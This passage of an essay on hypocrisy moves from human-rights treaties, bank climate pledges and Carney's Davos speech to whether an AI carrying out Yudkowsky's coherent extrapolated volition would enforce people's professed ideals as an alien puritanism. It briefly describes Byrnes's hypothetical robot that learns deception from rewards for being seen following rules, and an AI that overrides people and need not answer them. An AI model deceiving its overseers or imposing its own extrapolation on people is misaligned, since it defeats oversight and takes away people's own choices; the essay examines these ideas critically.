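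Hathaway and Simmons disagree about where treaties help most. Hathaway found the gains in full democracies, while Simmons found them mainly in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so. Neither found much benefit in secure dictatorships. *Justice Lost*, which examines the most abusive governments, gives little reason to expect that signing treaties improves their conduct. This fits the third step of the chain, that a promise improves a government's conduct only where people can safely repeat it in public.

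Later researchers questioned the scores that most of this work relies on. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over the years, searching harder and in more places for abuses and counting more acts as abuse, so a government that behaved as before would get worse scores. After adjusting for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved over time and that ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better conduct, the opposite of the earlier finding. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had foreseen part of the problem. They compared State Department reports on a sample of countries before and after ratification and found no systematic increase in what was written about torture. But they checked the quantity and detail of the reporting, and a stricter observer can judge the same prison more severely without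 writing more about it.

Fariss's conclusion is also disputed. In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued that his model gave heavy weight to rare mass killings and little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They replaced the scores for the common abuses with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they let every kind of abuse count, the improvement disappeared. The statistics therefore don't show whether empty promises usually make governments better or worse. The findings about conditions are a little more secure, because they agree with many histories of particular countries.

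In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies, including Czechoslovakia, signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly because it recognised the borders of post-war Europe, but it also contained a promise to respect human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite the political scientist Daniel Thomas, who found that activists in the socialist states used this empty commitment to press their governments. In January 1977 a group of Czechoslovak citizens that included Václav Havel published Charter 77, which asked the government to obey the Helsinki agreement and two United Nations covenants it had ratified. The government imprisoned several of them but did not dare to withdraw its signature. It fell in 1989, when the Soviet Union was no longer prepared to rescue it, so the Charter does not fully explain its fall.

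### Companies that talk ahead of their conduct

Companies also proclaim standards they do not meet. In "CSR as Aspirational Talk" (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that what a firm says about its social responsibility often describes what it would like to be. In their view, the gap between this talk and the firm's conduct is not necessarily a fault, because talking is itself a kind of action. Managers who announce an ideal have to spell out what it means, and their employees and customers begin to expect it. If firms could describe only what they already do, managers would become cautious and have no reason to announce anything ambitious.

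A firm that sincerely hopes to cut its pollution by half is not a hypocrite for saying so, unless it accepts praise as though it had already made the cuts. But it is hard to judge whether a promise for 2050 is sincere, because the managers who make it receive the credit immediately and will have retired before anyone can tell whether the firm kept it.

Sociologists of organisations call the separation of official policy from practice decoupling, and they think it is common wherever an organisation needs approval and nobody inspects its work. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez looked for it in *Business as Usual* (2024), using records of bank lending in 19 European countries. As with Hathaway's treaties, banks were rewarded for taking a position. Those that made climate commitments received better sustainability ratings, but they did not cut their lending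 to polluting industries any more than banks that had made no commitment.

The aspirational account predicts that firms' conduct would eventually have matched their talk, but many firms abandoned or weakened their promises too soon to test this. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, several large European banks followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025. The oil company BP promised in 2020 to cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030. It later weakened that promise, and in February 2025 it said that it would produce more oil and gas and spend less on renewable energy.

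The banks had gained customers' goodwill and better ratings from their pledges. By late 2024 Republican officials in several American states were accusing them of conspiring against the oil industry, and a new president hostile to climate policy was about to take office. The pledges now brought more trouble than credit, and the banks left, since nobody could sue them for doing so. Other firms kept their targets but stopped publicising them, which consultants call greenhushing. A firm that keeps its target without publicising it may be doing more good than one that publicises a target and ignores it, but critics will find it harder to notice if the first firm stops.

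Pledges like these are easier to withdraw than treaties or constitutions. A bank can leave an alliance by writing a letter, whereas Lincoln's opponents could not remove a sentence from the Declaration and had to argue about what it meant. Christensen and his colleagues are probably right that talk can lead to action inside a firm whose employees care about it. But outsiders have little power to hold a firm to an ideal it can withdraw without penalty, and the firm is most likely to withdraw it when keeping it becomes difficult.

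### When governments drop the pretence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore applied a similar analysis to American foreign policy in "The End of Hypocrisy", a 2013 *Foreign Affairs* essay. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *The end of U.S. hypocrisy* (2013), they argued that American hypocrisy mattered more than other countries' because the United States had built the institutions of the post-war order, such as the United Nations and the World Bank, and had justified them by liberal ideas, including democracy and the rule of law. Allies who believed in these ideas, or wanted to seem to, could follow American leadership without humiliation as long as nobody forced them to notice American misconduct.

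Farrell and Finnemore called America's ability to act hypocritically a strategic resource that few officials recognised. In the opening of their essay, which appears in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), they argued that the hypocrisy worked partly because it was sincere, since most American politicians did not realise how two-faced their country was. Runciman would have called this second-order hypocrisy and thought it more dangerous for being sincere.

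The leaks of secret documents by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden threatened this resource. In Good Authority's *The U.S. is losing its hypocrisy advantage*, a summary of their own argument, Farrell and Finnemore predicted an "accelerating hypocrisy collapse", because so many people had access to embarrassing documents that the government could no longer count on secrecy. They thought Washington might eventually have to practise what it preached. A reply in Crooked Timber's *More on US hypocrisy* questioned whether the leaks had exposed any duplicity. Experts already assumed that the United States spied on its allies, and the National Security Agency stated on its own website that it collected foreign intelligence. The reply is right that keeping a secret is not the same as claiming a virtue. But allied governments that had ignored what experts assumed found front-page documents harder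 to ignore.

The essay's hopeful prediction was that the pretence would probably end in reform, but a government can also stop professing the ideal. Farrell and Finnemore discussed this possibility in May 2017 in another essay for *Foreign Affairs*, "Trump's No Hypocrite". According to its subtitle, this was bad news for the international order. In *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, they defended a middle course. They thought that a United States without ideals would be cowardly and vicious, and that one whose deeds always matched its words could not work with governments that do bad things. Earlier presidents had managed by pretending not to know what some of their allies were doing.

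Mark Carney had helped to launch the wider coalition of climate alliances to which the banks had belonged. In January 2026, as prime minister of Canada, he gave a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos announcing the end of what he called a pleasant fiction. The speech, *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), retold a story from Havel's essay "The Power of the Powerless" (1978). A greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia puts a sign in his window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" Neither he nor anyone else believes it, but he wants to avoid trouble. The system survives because every shopkeeper does the same, and when one of them takes his sign down, others can see that the system rests on pretence.

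Carney said that Canada and countries like it had put up such a sign. They had praised the rules-based international order while knowing that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, trade rules bound some countries more than others, and international law applied more strictly to some offenders than others. The fiction was useful because American power kept sea lanes open, supported a stable financial system and provided collective security. But great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons against countries that depended on them. Carney asked governments and companies to take their signs down.

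Carney stopped claiming that states kept the rules, but he still supported the rules. He said that Canada remained committed to sovereignty, territorial integrity and human rights, and that middle powers should build the institutions they claimed to believe in. He resembled the honest hypocrites in Jordan and colleagues' experiments, who admitted their lapses. A great power that says the strong may do as they like has abandoned the standard as well. Carney thought this would harm even the great power. If such states abandoned "even the pretense of rules and values", he said, their allies would look for other partners and become harder to exploit.

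Carney's audience gave him a standing ovation, but Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, reported that Donald Trump was unimpressed. Skidelsky (2026), in *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies*, admired the speech. He wrote that the rules had always depended on the United States for enforcement, and that the fiction was useful because it disguised how much other free countries, especially in Europe, depended on America. If he is right, the American navy kept the sea lanes open, and the talk of rules mostly made the arrangement easier to accept. Losing that protection would then do more damage than dropping the talk. Dropping the talk would still matter to small states, though, because a government that calls itself the guardian of the rules has some reason to hesitate before breaking them in public.

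The comparison with the greengrocer is also imperfect. His sign supported a government that oppressed him, and he gained nothing from it except being left alone, whereas Canada prospered under the order it praised. Havel refused to repeat the regime's slogans, but he and the other signatories of Charter 77 also quoted its promises back to it. Quoting promises may be the better tactic for a weak country facing a strong one, at least while the strong one still cares about its reputation. Once it stops caring, the tactic no longer works, and Carney recommended building strength at home and making alliances instead.

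He also gave listeners a way to judge his own government when he said that middle powers should apply the same standards to allies and rivals. If they criticised economic intimidation from one side but kept silent about it from another, he said, they were keeping the sign in the window. In the same speech he opposed the tariffs the United States had threatened over Greenland, and announced new strategic partnerships with China and Qatar without criticising either country.

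## What extrapolating professed ideals would amplify

A government that breaks a standard it has proclaimed can still decide how to answer critics who quote the standard at it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for a machine to act on people's ideals without waiting for critics to shame them into it. He thought a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, should predict what people would want under better conditions, such as being "more the people we wished we were", and act on that prediction. Most people wish they were better than they are, so ideals they profess but do not live by could influence what the AI did.

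### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred would make if he knew the facts his volition, and he calls working it out extrapolation. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to all of humankind. The AI would ask what people would want under four conditions:

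1. They knew more. Fred would then ask for box B.
2. They thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They were more the people they wished they were. Desires that a person has but would rather not have would lose some of their influence.
4. They had grown up farther together. The AI would predict how people would change by living and arguing with one another, because nobody really makes his decisions alone in a padded cell.

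The AI would use a detailed model of each person's mind to predict what they would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. It would then act where the predicted wishes of many people agree, which is the "coherent" part. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from writing their own morals into an AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. He thought that people today might be as wrong about some ordinary practice as earlier generations were about slavery, and he wanted the AI to find the mistake early. Standards that people profess but do not yet keep are an obvious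 place to look for such mistakes.

Yudkowsky considered part of the 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete within two days, and he warned readers that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept it but added more warnings. On Arbital, he recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and even then for their second AI rather than their first. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that it probably wasn't a good idea for humans of present intelligence to try it, however long they deliberated. CEV is still useful for thinking about hypocrisy because it takes into account who people wish to be as well as who they are.

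### Fred's hatred and Ruth's giving

Yudkowsky explains the third condition with a second story. Fred decides to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the public-spirited reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope will grow stronger as he ages, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. He distinguishes what is "human", meaning what we are, from what is "humane", meaning what we wish we were.

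Fred is a hypocrite because he claims a concern for others that he does not have. Extrapolation would favour the ideal he was about to betray, but his case is easy because his moral belief, private hope and predicted future all agree, whereas in many people they conflict.

Suppose Ruth earns £40,000 a year and gives 1 per cent of it to charity. She privately wishes she gave 3 per cent. She tells other people that everyone should give 10 per cent, and lets them assume she does.

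| If the AI goes by | Ruth gives each year | A thousand people like Ruth give |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | £400 | £400,000 |
| What she privately wishes | £1,200 | £1,200,000 |
| What she tells others | £4,000 | £4,000,000 |

An AI that went by Ruth's conduct would conclude that she prefers her other spending to giving more. It might still revise that conclusion if she gives little because she wrongly believes that charities waste the money, since the first condition would correct her mistake. But it would ignore her regret, and by the same reasoning it would have to conclude that an alcoholic who longs to stop drinking wants another drink.

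Ruth may be wishing for an extra £800 to reach the poor, in which case the AI could arrange the payment, or she may be wishing to become a woman who gives it gladly. If the AI took the money and left her character alone, she would go on resenting the loss, but changing her character would be much more drastic than setting up a standing order. Yudkowsky's wording suggests that the AI should predict what the more generous Ruth would choose and act on that for the Ruth who exists now.

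What Ruth says differs from what she wishes in more than the amount. She said that everyone should give 10 per cent, so an AI that acted on her statement would also take money from neighbours who never agreed. She may also have allowed for people falling short. If people typically do about a third of what others urge them to do, saying 10 is a sensible way to get roughly 3, the share she would like to give. Parents do the same when they tell a teenager to be home by ten and expect him at eleven. An AI that took Ruth literally would then collect more than three times what she was aiming for.

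Professed ideals would also make people seem more united than they are. A thousand people who all say 10 per cent in public may privately wish for anything from 1 to 20. CEV calls for action where people's wishes agree, and an AI that mistook their public statements for their wishes would find near-unanimity on 10.

Yudkowsky does not say how much each kind of evidence should count. The word "wished" points to Ruth's 3 per cent. But in Fred's case he gives weight to what he calls a verbal moral belief, and Ruth may sincerely believe that everyone ought to give 10 per cent without wanting to do so herself. He also gives some weight to a person's immediate decisions, which brings in the 1 per cent. The definition is harder still to apply because, before weighing any of a person's desires, the AI must ask which of them she would want it to consider. If Ruth answered as she talks at dinner parties,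 she would rule out her wish to keep the money, and the AI would never weigh it.

The AI in Yudkowsky's paper could at least tell a lie from a belief, because it has a detailed model of Ruth's mind. But he also allowed that a very rough model built from little information might predict some of what humanity wants. Such a model would probably have to rely on what people say and write, and people write down their standards far more often than their lapses.

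### Ideals adopted for show

Ruth's 10 per cent is a reputational ideal, one that people profess mainly because others approve of it. If the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is right about where ideals come from, an AI that discarded such ideals and kept only those people hold for their own reasons would have very few left.

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, thinks people's brains treat pleasing someone they are dealing with as a reward in its own right, much like food, and that imagining the other person's reaction also triggers this reward. People can therefore feel proud of following a rule when nobody is watching, and having an admirable desire feels good even before they act on it. Byrnes concludes that the desires people endorse as truly their own are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and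 idols. This is why someone can want sweets without wanting to want them, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. People who reflect on such conflicts can plan against their own urges, and may change their behaviour a great deal.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following rules, and to become deceptive. The robot resembles Uriah Heep, who acts humble only for an audience. Most people's concern for approval also affects how they behave in private, so an ideal they first professed to win approval may come to guide them.

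The brain circuit in Byrnes's account is a hypothesis, but other researchers have a similar view of pride. The World Economic Forum's *How pride actually benefits the greater good* (2018) reports a study led by the psychologist Daniel Sznycer, who thinks pride evolved as an internal reward for acts that make others value us. Foragers had no hospitals or police, so they needed their companions to think them worth helping in bad times.

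If approval produces most ideals, people's ideals depend on their company. Byrnes's example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Most people who heard of it used to assume that the donor really wanted the money and status. It has become more common since a community grew up that admires it. Among those donors Ruth might wish to give 30 per cent, while among people who admire thrift she might be content to give 1 per cent. The fourth condition, under which people grow up farther together, does not settle how much she would wish to give, because that would depend on whose good opinion she grew up wanting.

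The economist Robin Hanson, who has long written about hypocrisy on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, is more suspicious of ideals. He draws on construal-level theory, Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's psychological account of how distance affects thinking. In near mode, people think about concrete, present choices, such as whether to hand over £20 today. In far mode, they think about distant or abstract questions, such as how much a good person gives, and they give ideals more weight. Hanson suspects that far mode evolved largely to make a good impression, since noble talk about remote matters wins allies and requires little sacrifice, while people use near mode for decisions that have consequences.

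What humankind would want if it were wiser is a very remote and abstract question. If Hanson is right, an AI that favoured the people we wish we were would act on the part of the mind that evolved for show and overrule the part that weighs the sacrifices. Ruth, for instance, would understand in near mode what 10 per cent means only when the £4,000 left her account.

Experiments give this theory mixed support. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongs more harshly and good deeds more favourably when they imagined them as distant. Žeželj and Jokić repeated the experiments with larger samples in 2014. They found the effect for social distance, but no consistent effect for distance in time.

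Some of Hanson's readers have replied that people need not hold an ideal for the reasons it evolved. Someone who learns that people came to praise truthfulness in order to look trustworthy can still decide to be truthful, and can use the ideal to push himself to be more truthful than he would otherwise be. Failing to live by an ideal doesn't show that a person doesn't care about it, just as depression doesn't show that someone doesn't care about being happy. Hanson himself may be truthful for reasons other than looking trustworthy. His friend Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2015), remarked that Hanson goes out of his way to tell people they are hypocrites, and that his candour brings him mockery and abuse. A man who wanted only to impress people would have stopped, though Caplan adds that Hanson also has many admirers.

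The wish to impress can distort how people pursue an ideal, as well as leave it unmet. *The curse of identity* (Sotala 2011) describes how this happened to its author, the Finnish writer Kaj Sotala. As a student he wanted to help humanity prepare for superintelligent AI. He taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed, tried to study at twice the recommended pace, and burned out for years. Later he became spokesman of the Finnish Pirate Party, although he hated talking to strangers on the phone and thought slowly in interviews, and he believed he had damaged the cause. He also spent time sitting beside Yudkowsky to keep him at work on a book, which was useful but made him unhappy because he felt that anyone could have done it. Sotala concluded that each time, without his noticing, his mind had replaced the goal of helping a cause with the goal of appearing to do prestigious work for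 it. He thought charities struggle to fill dull but necessary jobs for the same reason.

An AI that extrapolated the student's conduct would have helped him work even longer hours. Sotala himself, once he saw the pattern, gave up the difficult mathematics he had been attempting for its prestige. He chose easier courses that let him finish his degree, and he still wanted to help the cause. Self-knowledge had separated the goal from the display. (It had not cured him of wanting approval, and he admitted to refreshing the page to see whether readers had voted for his post.)

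Self-knowledge can also lead someone to abandon an ideal. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes out of what he believes is goodness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind. In this version, Yudkowsky drops the separate condition about the people we wish we were. Instead, he has the AI extrapolate people's knowledge, the arguments they have considered, and their self-knowledge, with some self-control. He admits that this leaves open which parts of a person should control the others.

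These cases suggest that whether a person would keep an ideal after learning why he holds it is a better test than whether it began as a bid for approval. Fred would keep his belief that hatred does not justify killing, while the campaigner would lose interest in shoes. Ruth might keep the 3 per cent and drop the 10. An AI that relied only on what people profess could not apply this test, because these people all sound equally sincere about their standards.

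### The defences of hypocrisy when an AI acts on the ideal

The earlier defenders of hypocrisy did not have CEV in mind, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. They all assumed that people whose words and deeds differ would go on living with the difference and decide for themselves what to do about it.

The tribute claim holds up best, because it concerns evidence. Feigned virtue is evidence that the pretender expects somebody who matters to him to care about the virtue, but it does not show an AI how much people want the virtue enforced. If everyone in a village feigned respect for a rule they privately found pointless, an AI that went by what they professed would impose the rule on people who would be glad to lose it. People would also talk differently if they knew that a machine would carry out whatever they professed. Saying "10 per cent" would then cost Ruth £3,600 a year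 more than she gives now, so she would probably say something closer to what she meant, or nothing at all, and much of the tribute would disappear.

Swift wanted people to hide their vices so that others would not copy them. This is a reason to conceal vice, but it gives no support to acting on the ideal that hypocrites profess. An AI that enforced the ideal would leave little vice to hide, but that benefit would come from the enforcement rather than the hypocrites' pretence.

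The idea that pretence trains the pretender transfers badly to an AI that acts on extrapolated ideals. Westra and Kelly's Alice became a vegan by repeatedly refusing meat in front of her friends. If an outside power had removed meat from the shops because of her first announcement, she would have eaten the same diet and learned nothing. Practice also lets a person find out whether an ideal suits her. A woman who raises her giving from 1 per cent to 3 may discover that she could manage 5, or that 3 leaves her unable to help her own mother. The AI could try to predict the result of this practice and act on it at once, but she would then live under rules suited to a character she had not yet developed.

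Critics can hold the powerful to their professed ideals by quoting them, but the effect depends on how the powerful can respond. A government under pressure can reform, make excuses, delay, or argue that the standard is wrong and revise it. An AI that carried out the ideal would take these choices away from the government. James Madison defended the secrecy of the Constitutional Convention by arguing that public commitment alone could trap honest delegates in opinions they no longer held. An AI that enforced a delegate's first speech would leave him no way to change his position.

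But the slaveholders who praised liberty also had time to answer their critics, postpone change and add exceptions, and slaves suffered for nearly ninety years as a result. An AI that had acted in 1776 on the Declaration of Independence, as Frederick Douglass later understood it, would have done more good than Douglass's irony could. This is the strongest argument for acting on professed ideals, because the people who needed time to adjust were not the people who suffered in the meantime.

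Other professed ideals have looked worse in practice. Many American politicians who voted to prohibit alcohol kept drinking it. Warren Harding supported the ban as a senator and later served whisky to his friends in the White House. Prohibition took effect in 1920 and brought thirteen years of bootlegging and gang violence. People could evade the law and, after seeing its effects, repeal it. An AI that treated the vote as what the nation really wanted and enforced the law perfectly would have prevented the evasion, and perhaps the repeal as well.

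Yudkowsky's answer is that CEV should be able to rewrite or abolish itself, and that if people would predictably object to a rule later, the rule should change now. On this view, a good enough AI would have foreseen the repeal of Prohibition and never imposed the ban. This depends on how well a machine can predict objections that people discover only by living under a rule. Yudkowsky was wary of people who make such predictions. He thought we should accept a friend's disagreement once the friend has heard the argument, and should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He would let the AI act on such predictions, with safeguards such as a human judge with an off switch. He also thought the AI should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning, so that they would go on inventing their own philosophies. People could therefore disagree with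 the AI, but it would not have to answer them. In Elster's account, by contrast, public argument restrains selfish speakers because listeners can question their reasons and reject their proposals.

When hypocrisy is defended for the sake of political peace, professions are sometimes a better guide for an AI than private feelings. Shklar valued a snobbish customer's politeness to a shop assistant whatever he was thinking, and an AI would do better to go by his manners than by his contempt. In other cases, either guide could mislead it. Ian Paisley and Martin McGuinness smiled at each other in public while they shared a government in Northern Ireland, and the arrangement worked because nobody forced them to make their feelings and manners match. An AI that took the early smiles for trust might have removed the safeguards each side still needed, and one that acted on their private feelings might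 have ended the government.

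## Whether extrapolated ideals would become an alien puritanism

People profess many standards on the understanding that nobody will keep them fully. Police guidance in Britain, for example, suggests acting against a driver in a 30 mph zone only from 35 mph. Most people who support the limit know that drivers go slightly over it. A device in every car that enforced exactly 30 would impose a stricter rule than the one they supported, even though the posted limit stayed the same.

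People say that everyone should be truthful, patient, sober and generous, but they also tell white lies, lose their patience and drink a second glass of wine. An AI that carried out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might enforce many such ideals at once. The objection is that this would impose an alien puritanism, a strict code that comes from human ideals but that no human community has ever lived by.

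The objection applies only to some standards. In a town that condemns wife-beating but whose police ignore it, only the violent men would lose if the police closed the gap between what people profess and what they do. The gap matters where it leaves room for something worth keeping, such as an unwritten exception or a pleasure that the standard ignores.

### Ideals that daily life has not tested

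In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one reason to expect trouble from extrapolated ideals. He asks readers to imagine a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies are a poor guide to how they treat a neighbour, since any of them could be rude or kind, but a better guide to how they vote and which charities they support. If one of them had complete power to redesign the universe, ideology would matter most and character would hardly matter.

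Armstrong attributes the difference to near-mode and far-mode thinking. In near mode, people deal with one another every day, and very different moral systems recommend much the same conduct. Nobody has to live in a far-mode paradise, so it stays pristine in the imagination. Armstrong thinks one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others, and quite possibly for the person who imagined it.

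Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) acts where people's wishes agree, but its condition that people be "more the people we wished we were" draws on far-mode ideals, where people differ most. Armstrong thinks the further condition that they had grown up farther together only obscures this difficulty. He would instead find out what people want in common before extrapolating.

Disagreement might protect people from puritanism. The Christian and the libertarian would block each other's paradises, leaving the AI with no shared ideal to act on. The greater danger comes from an ideal that people of every ideology praise but none has tried to live by fully, such as being less selfish.

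*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives reasons to expect less disagreement than Armstrong expects. It observes that human brains are very similar, and that people have converged a good deal on morality even though modern life is very different from the conditions in which humans evolved. People's non-moral wishes also mostly concern their own lives, so those who disagree can live differently. That works for someone who wants a quiet house by the sea, but not for a puritan, whose wishes are about how everyone else lives.

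Competition for status can make ideals stricter as well as purer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks that morality is largely a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because talking about status tends to lower one's own. The journalist Will Storr, whose book *The Status Game* influenced Dai, cites a study of 11,672 American organ donations, only 31 of them anonymous. In a contest for moral status, a person gains little by meeting a standard that everybody meets. If his friends praise giving 5 per cent of one's income, he has to praise giving 10 to stand out, and somebody else will then praise giving 15. The amount they give may not change. An AI that treated the latest figure as the group's ideal would enforce a standard that nobody had chosen for its own sake.

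Dai also worries about what people would ask an obedient AI to do. Someone who says he wants to become more moral may partly mean that he wants fewer doubts about what he already believes. Philosophers, who win respect by reconsidering their views, may be unusual in wanting the opposite. One reply is that people's real values are largely fixed, and that status games affect only the values they pretend to have. An AI that could read minds could then identify the real values. But if Steven Byrnes is right that the wish for approval also shapes the ideals people sincerely hold, there may be no clear boundary between real and pretended values.

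### One acceptable step at a time

In "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death", Armstrong applies extrapolation to a single person with good intentions, himself. It goes through seven versions of him:

1. He wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. His more altruistic self becomes a perfect utilitarian towards humans, and cares more about animals.
3. The next self sees no good reason to rank humans above animals, and cares equally about all sentient creatures.
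4. The next worries that nobody can say exactly what sentience is, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. The next finds the boundary between living and non-living things just as unclear, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. The next thinks that there may be beauty in everything, and so he values everything.
7. The last sees animals eating one another and destroying valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

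Armstrong argues that a series of selves could each approve of the next and still end in one that would appal the first, though he does not claim that this would happen. He might trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but not to want to be the right person. He also gives the last self no credit for having started out as him, since torture could also lead him from his present values to almost any others. He answers the objection that he would have chosen this path freely by saying that, now he knows where it ends, he must choose a different one.

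Some of these steps are bad reasoning. Readers of the post pointed out that a vague boundary between living and non-living things doesn't mean a rock matters as much as a dog, and that deciding to value "all worthwhile things" is circular. A self who knew more and thought faster ought to notice such mistakes. But another chain of steps might contain no obvious mistake, and no one in the discussion could state a general rule for telling a safe step from a dangerous one.

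Two other criticisms apply more directly to professed ideals. One reader suggested that "more altruism" is something people think they should say, and that it is too vague to preserve what they value. Another thought that someone who wants to help a stranger wants the stranger's life to improve, whereas someone who wants to be more altruistic is thinking about himself. A wish to end somebody's hunger is satisfied once that person has enough to eat, but one can repeat a wish to be more generous than one is now after every increase.

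Suppose Ruth earns £40,000, privately wishes she gave 3 per cent of it, and at every stage would approve of becoming someone who gave 50 per cent more. Her next three selves give 4.5, 6.75 and about 10.1 per cent. Her eighth gives 77 per cent and lives on roughly £9,200 a year, although each self would have approved of the next.

### Wolf's moral saints

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a sensible person should not want to be morally perfect. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints.

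Wolf describes two types of moral saint. A loving saint finds his happiness in other people's, so he gives up everything else gladly. A rational saint wants what most people want and gives it up out of duty. Neither has time to play the oboe or improve his tennis, because he could always spend that time raising money for the hungry. In *Wolf on Moral Saints*, a handout for philosophy students, Sider calls this "crowding out", since extreme moral virtues leave little room for non-moral ones. A saint would also have trouble enjoying a cruel joke or justifying an expensive dinner. Wolf suspects that the loving saint is blind to much of what makes life worth living, and that the rational saint may act from something like fear or self-hatred.

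Wolf thought that a person could be excellent in nonmoral ways and that moral reasons need not always come first, though she was not recommending that people behave badly. On her view, an AI that made people as moral as they say everyone should be would take away things they have good reason to keep.

In *Saints*, Robert Adams (1984) argued that Susan Wolf had described the wrong people. He thought that those we first think of as saints, such as St Francis of Assisi, fascinated almost everyone who dealt with them and attracted a large proportion of those people. He also wrote that only saints can know certain considerable joys. This is a good reply to the charge that saints are dull, but it gives little support to an AI that would impose their way of life. Francis chose poverty, and someone forced into it by an AI would probably have few of his joys.

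Wolf's argument also weakens the objection it seems to support. CEV refers to the people we wish we were, and if she is right, most of us have no good reason to wish to be saints. People also wish that they were funnier, better cooks or more patient at the piano. An AI that counted all these wishes might predict that an idealised Ruth would give away more money and still go to the theatre. Many people praise saints in public but would not want to live with one. Puritanism would therefore be more likely if the AI gave extra weight to moral wishes because people state them more often and more solemnly.

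### Prohibition as a test

Americans wrote a professed ideal into their constitution when they adopted Prohibition. Reformers had campaigned against drink for almost a century, and by 1919 most states already had some form of prohibition. Many of these laws had loopholes. Virginia's took effect in 1916 and let a household order a quart of spirits a month from outside the state, so a Virginian could vote to close the saloons and still have whisky at home.

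The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, prohibited making, selling and transporting "intoxicating liquors", but not drinking them. Some supporters thought the term meant only spirits. But Congress set the limit at half a per cent alcohol in the Volstead Act, which enforced the amendment, and so banned ordinary beer and wine too.

Nobody kept reliable records of illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals to estimate consumption. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Prohibition therefore reduced drinking, but by much less once suppliers and customers had adapted.

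Enforcement became harsher as evasion spread. The federal government began with only about 1,500 agents. It had long required manufacturers to poison industrial alcohol so that nobody would drink it, and in the late 1920s, when bootleggers were selling it anyway, officials made the mixture deadlier. Wayne Wheeler, the Anti-Saloon League's chief lobbyist, argued that people who drank it were committing suicide. In 1928 a Michigan court sentenced Etta Mae Miller, a mother of ten, to life in prison for selling two pints of gin, because it was her fourth offence. The next year Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first sale from six months to five years. Few people who voted to close the saloons can have had such punishments in mind.

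A federal commission reported in 1931 that people were widely violating Prohibition, yet most of its members opposed repeal. The newspaper columnist Franklin P. Adams responded with a poem that listed Prohibition's failures and ended "Nevertheless, we're for it." The states ratified repeal two years later. By then the Depression had made governments eager for alcohol taxes and brewery jobs, so repeal does not prove that voters had stopped admiring sobriety. Mississippi kept its own ban until 1966, but the state taxed the illegal trade from the 1940s, and voters apparently liked having both the ban and the whisky.

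The comparison between Prohibition and CEV holds in one important respect, since many voters endorsed the ideal with an unspoken exception for themselves, and officials who took it literally produced something much more severe. It fails in other respects. Many drinkers were not hypocrites, since Catholics, immigrants and people in the large cities had often opposed the ban openly. The bootlegging and poisonings came from human attempts to enforce a law that people could evade, and an AI able to enforce it perfectly would have caused neither. Americans never lived in a completely dry country, so their experience cannot show whether they would have hated it or grown used to it.

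### Concrete situations instead of slogans

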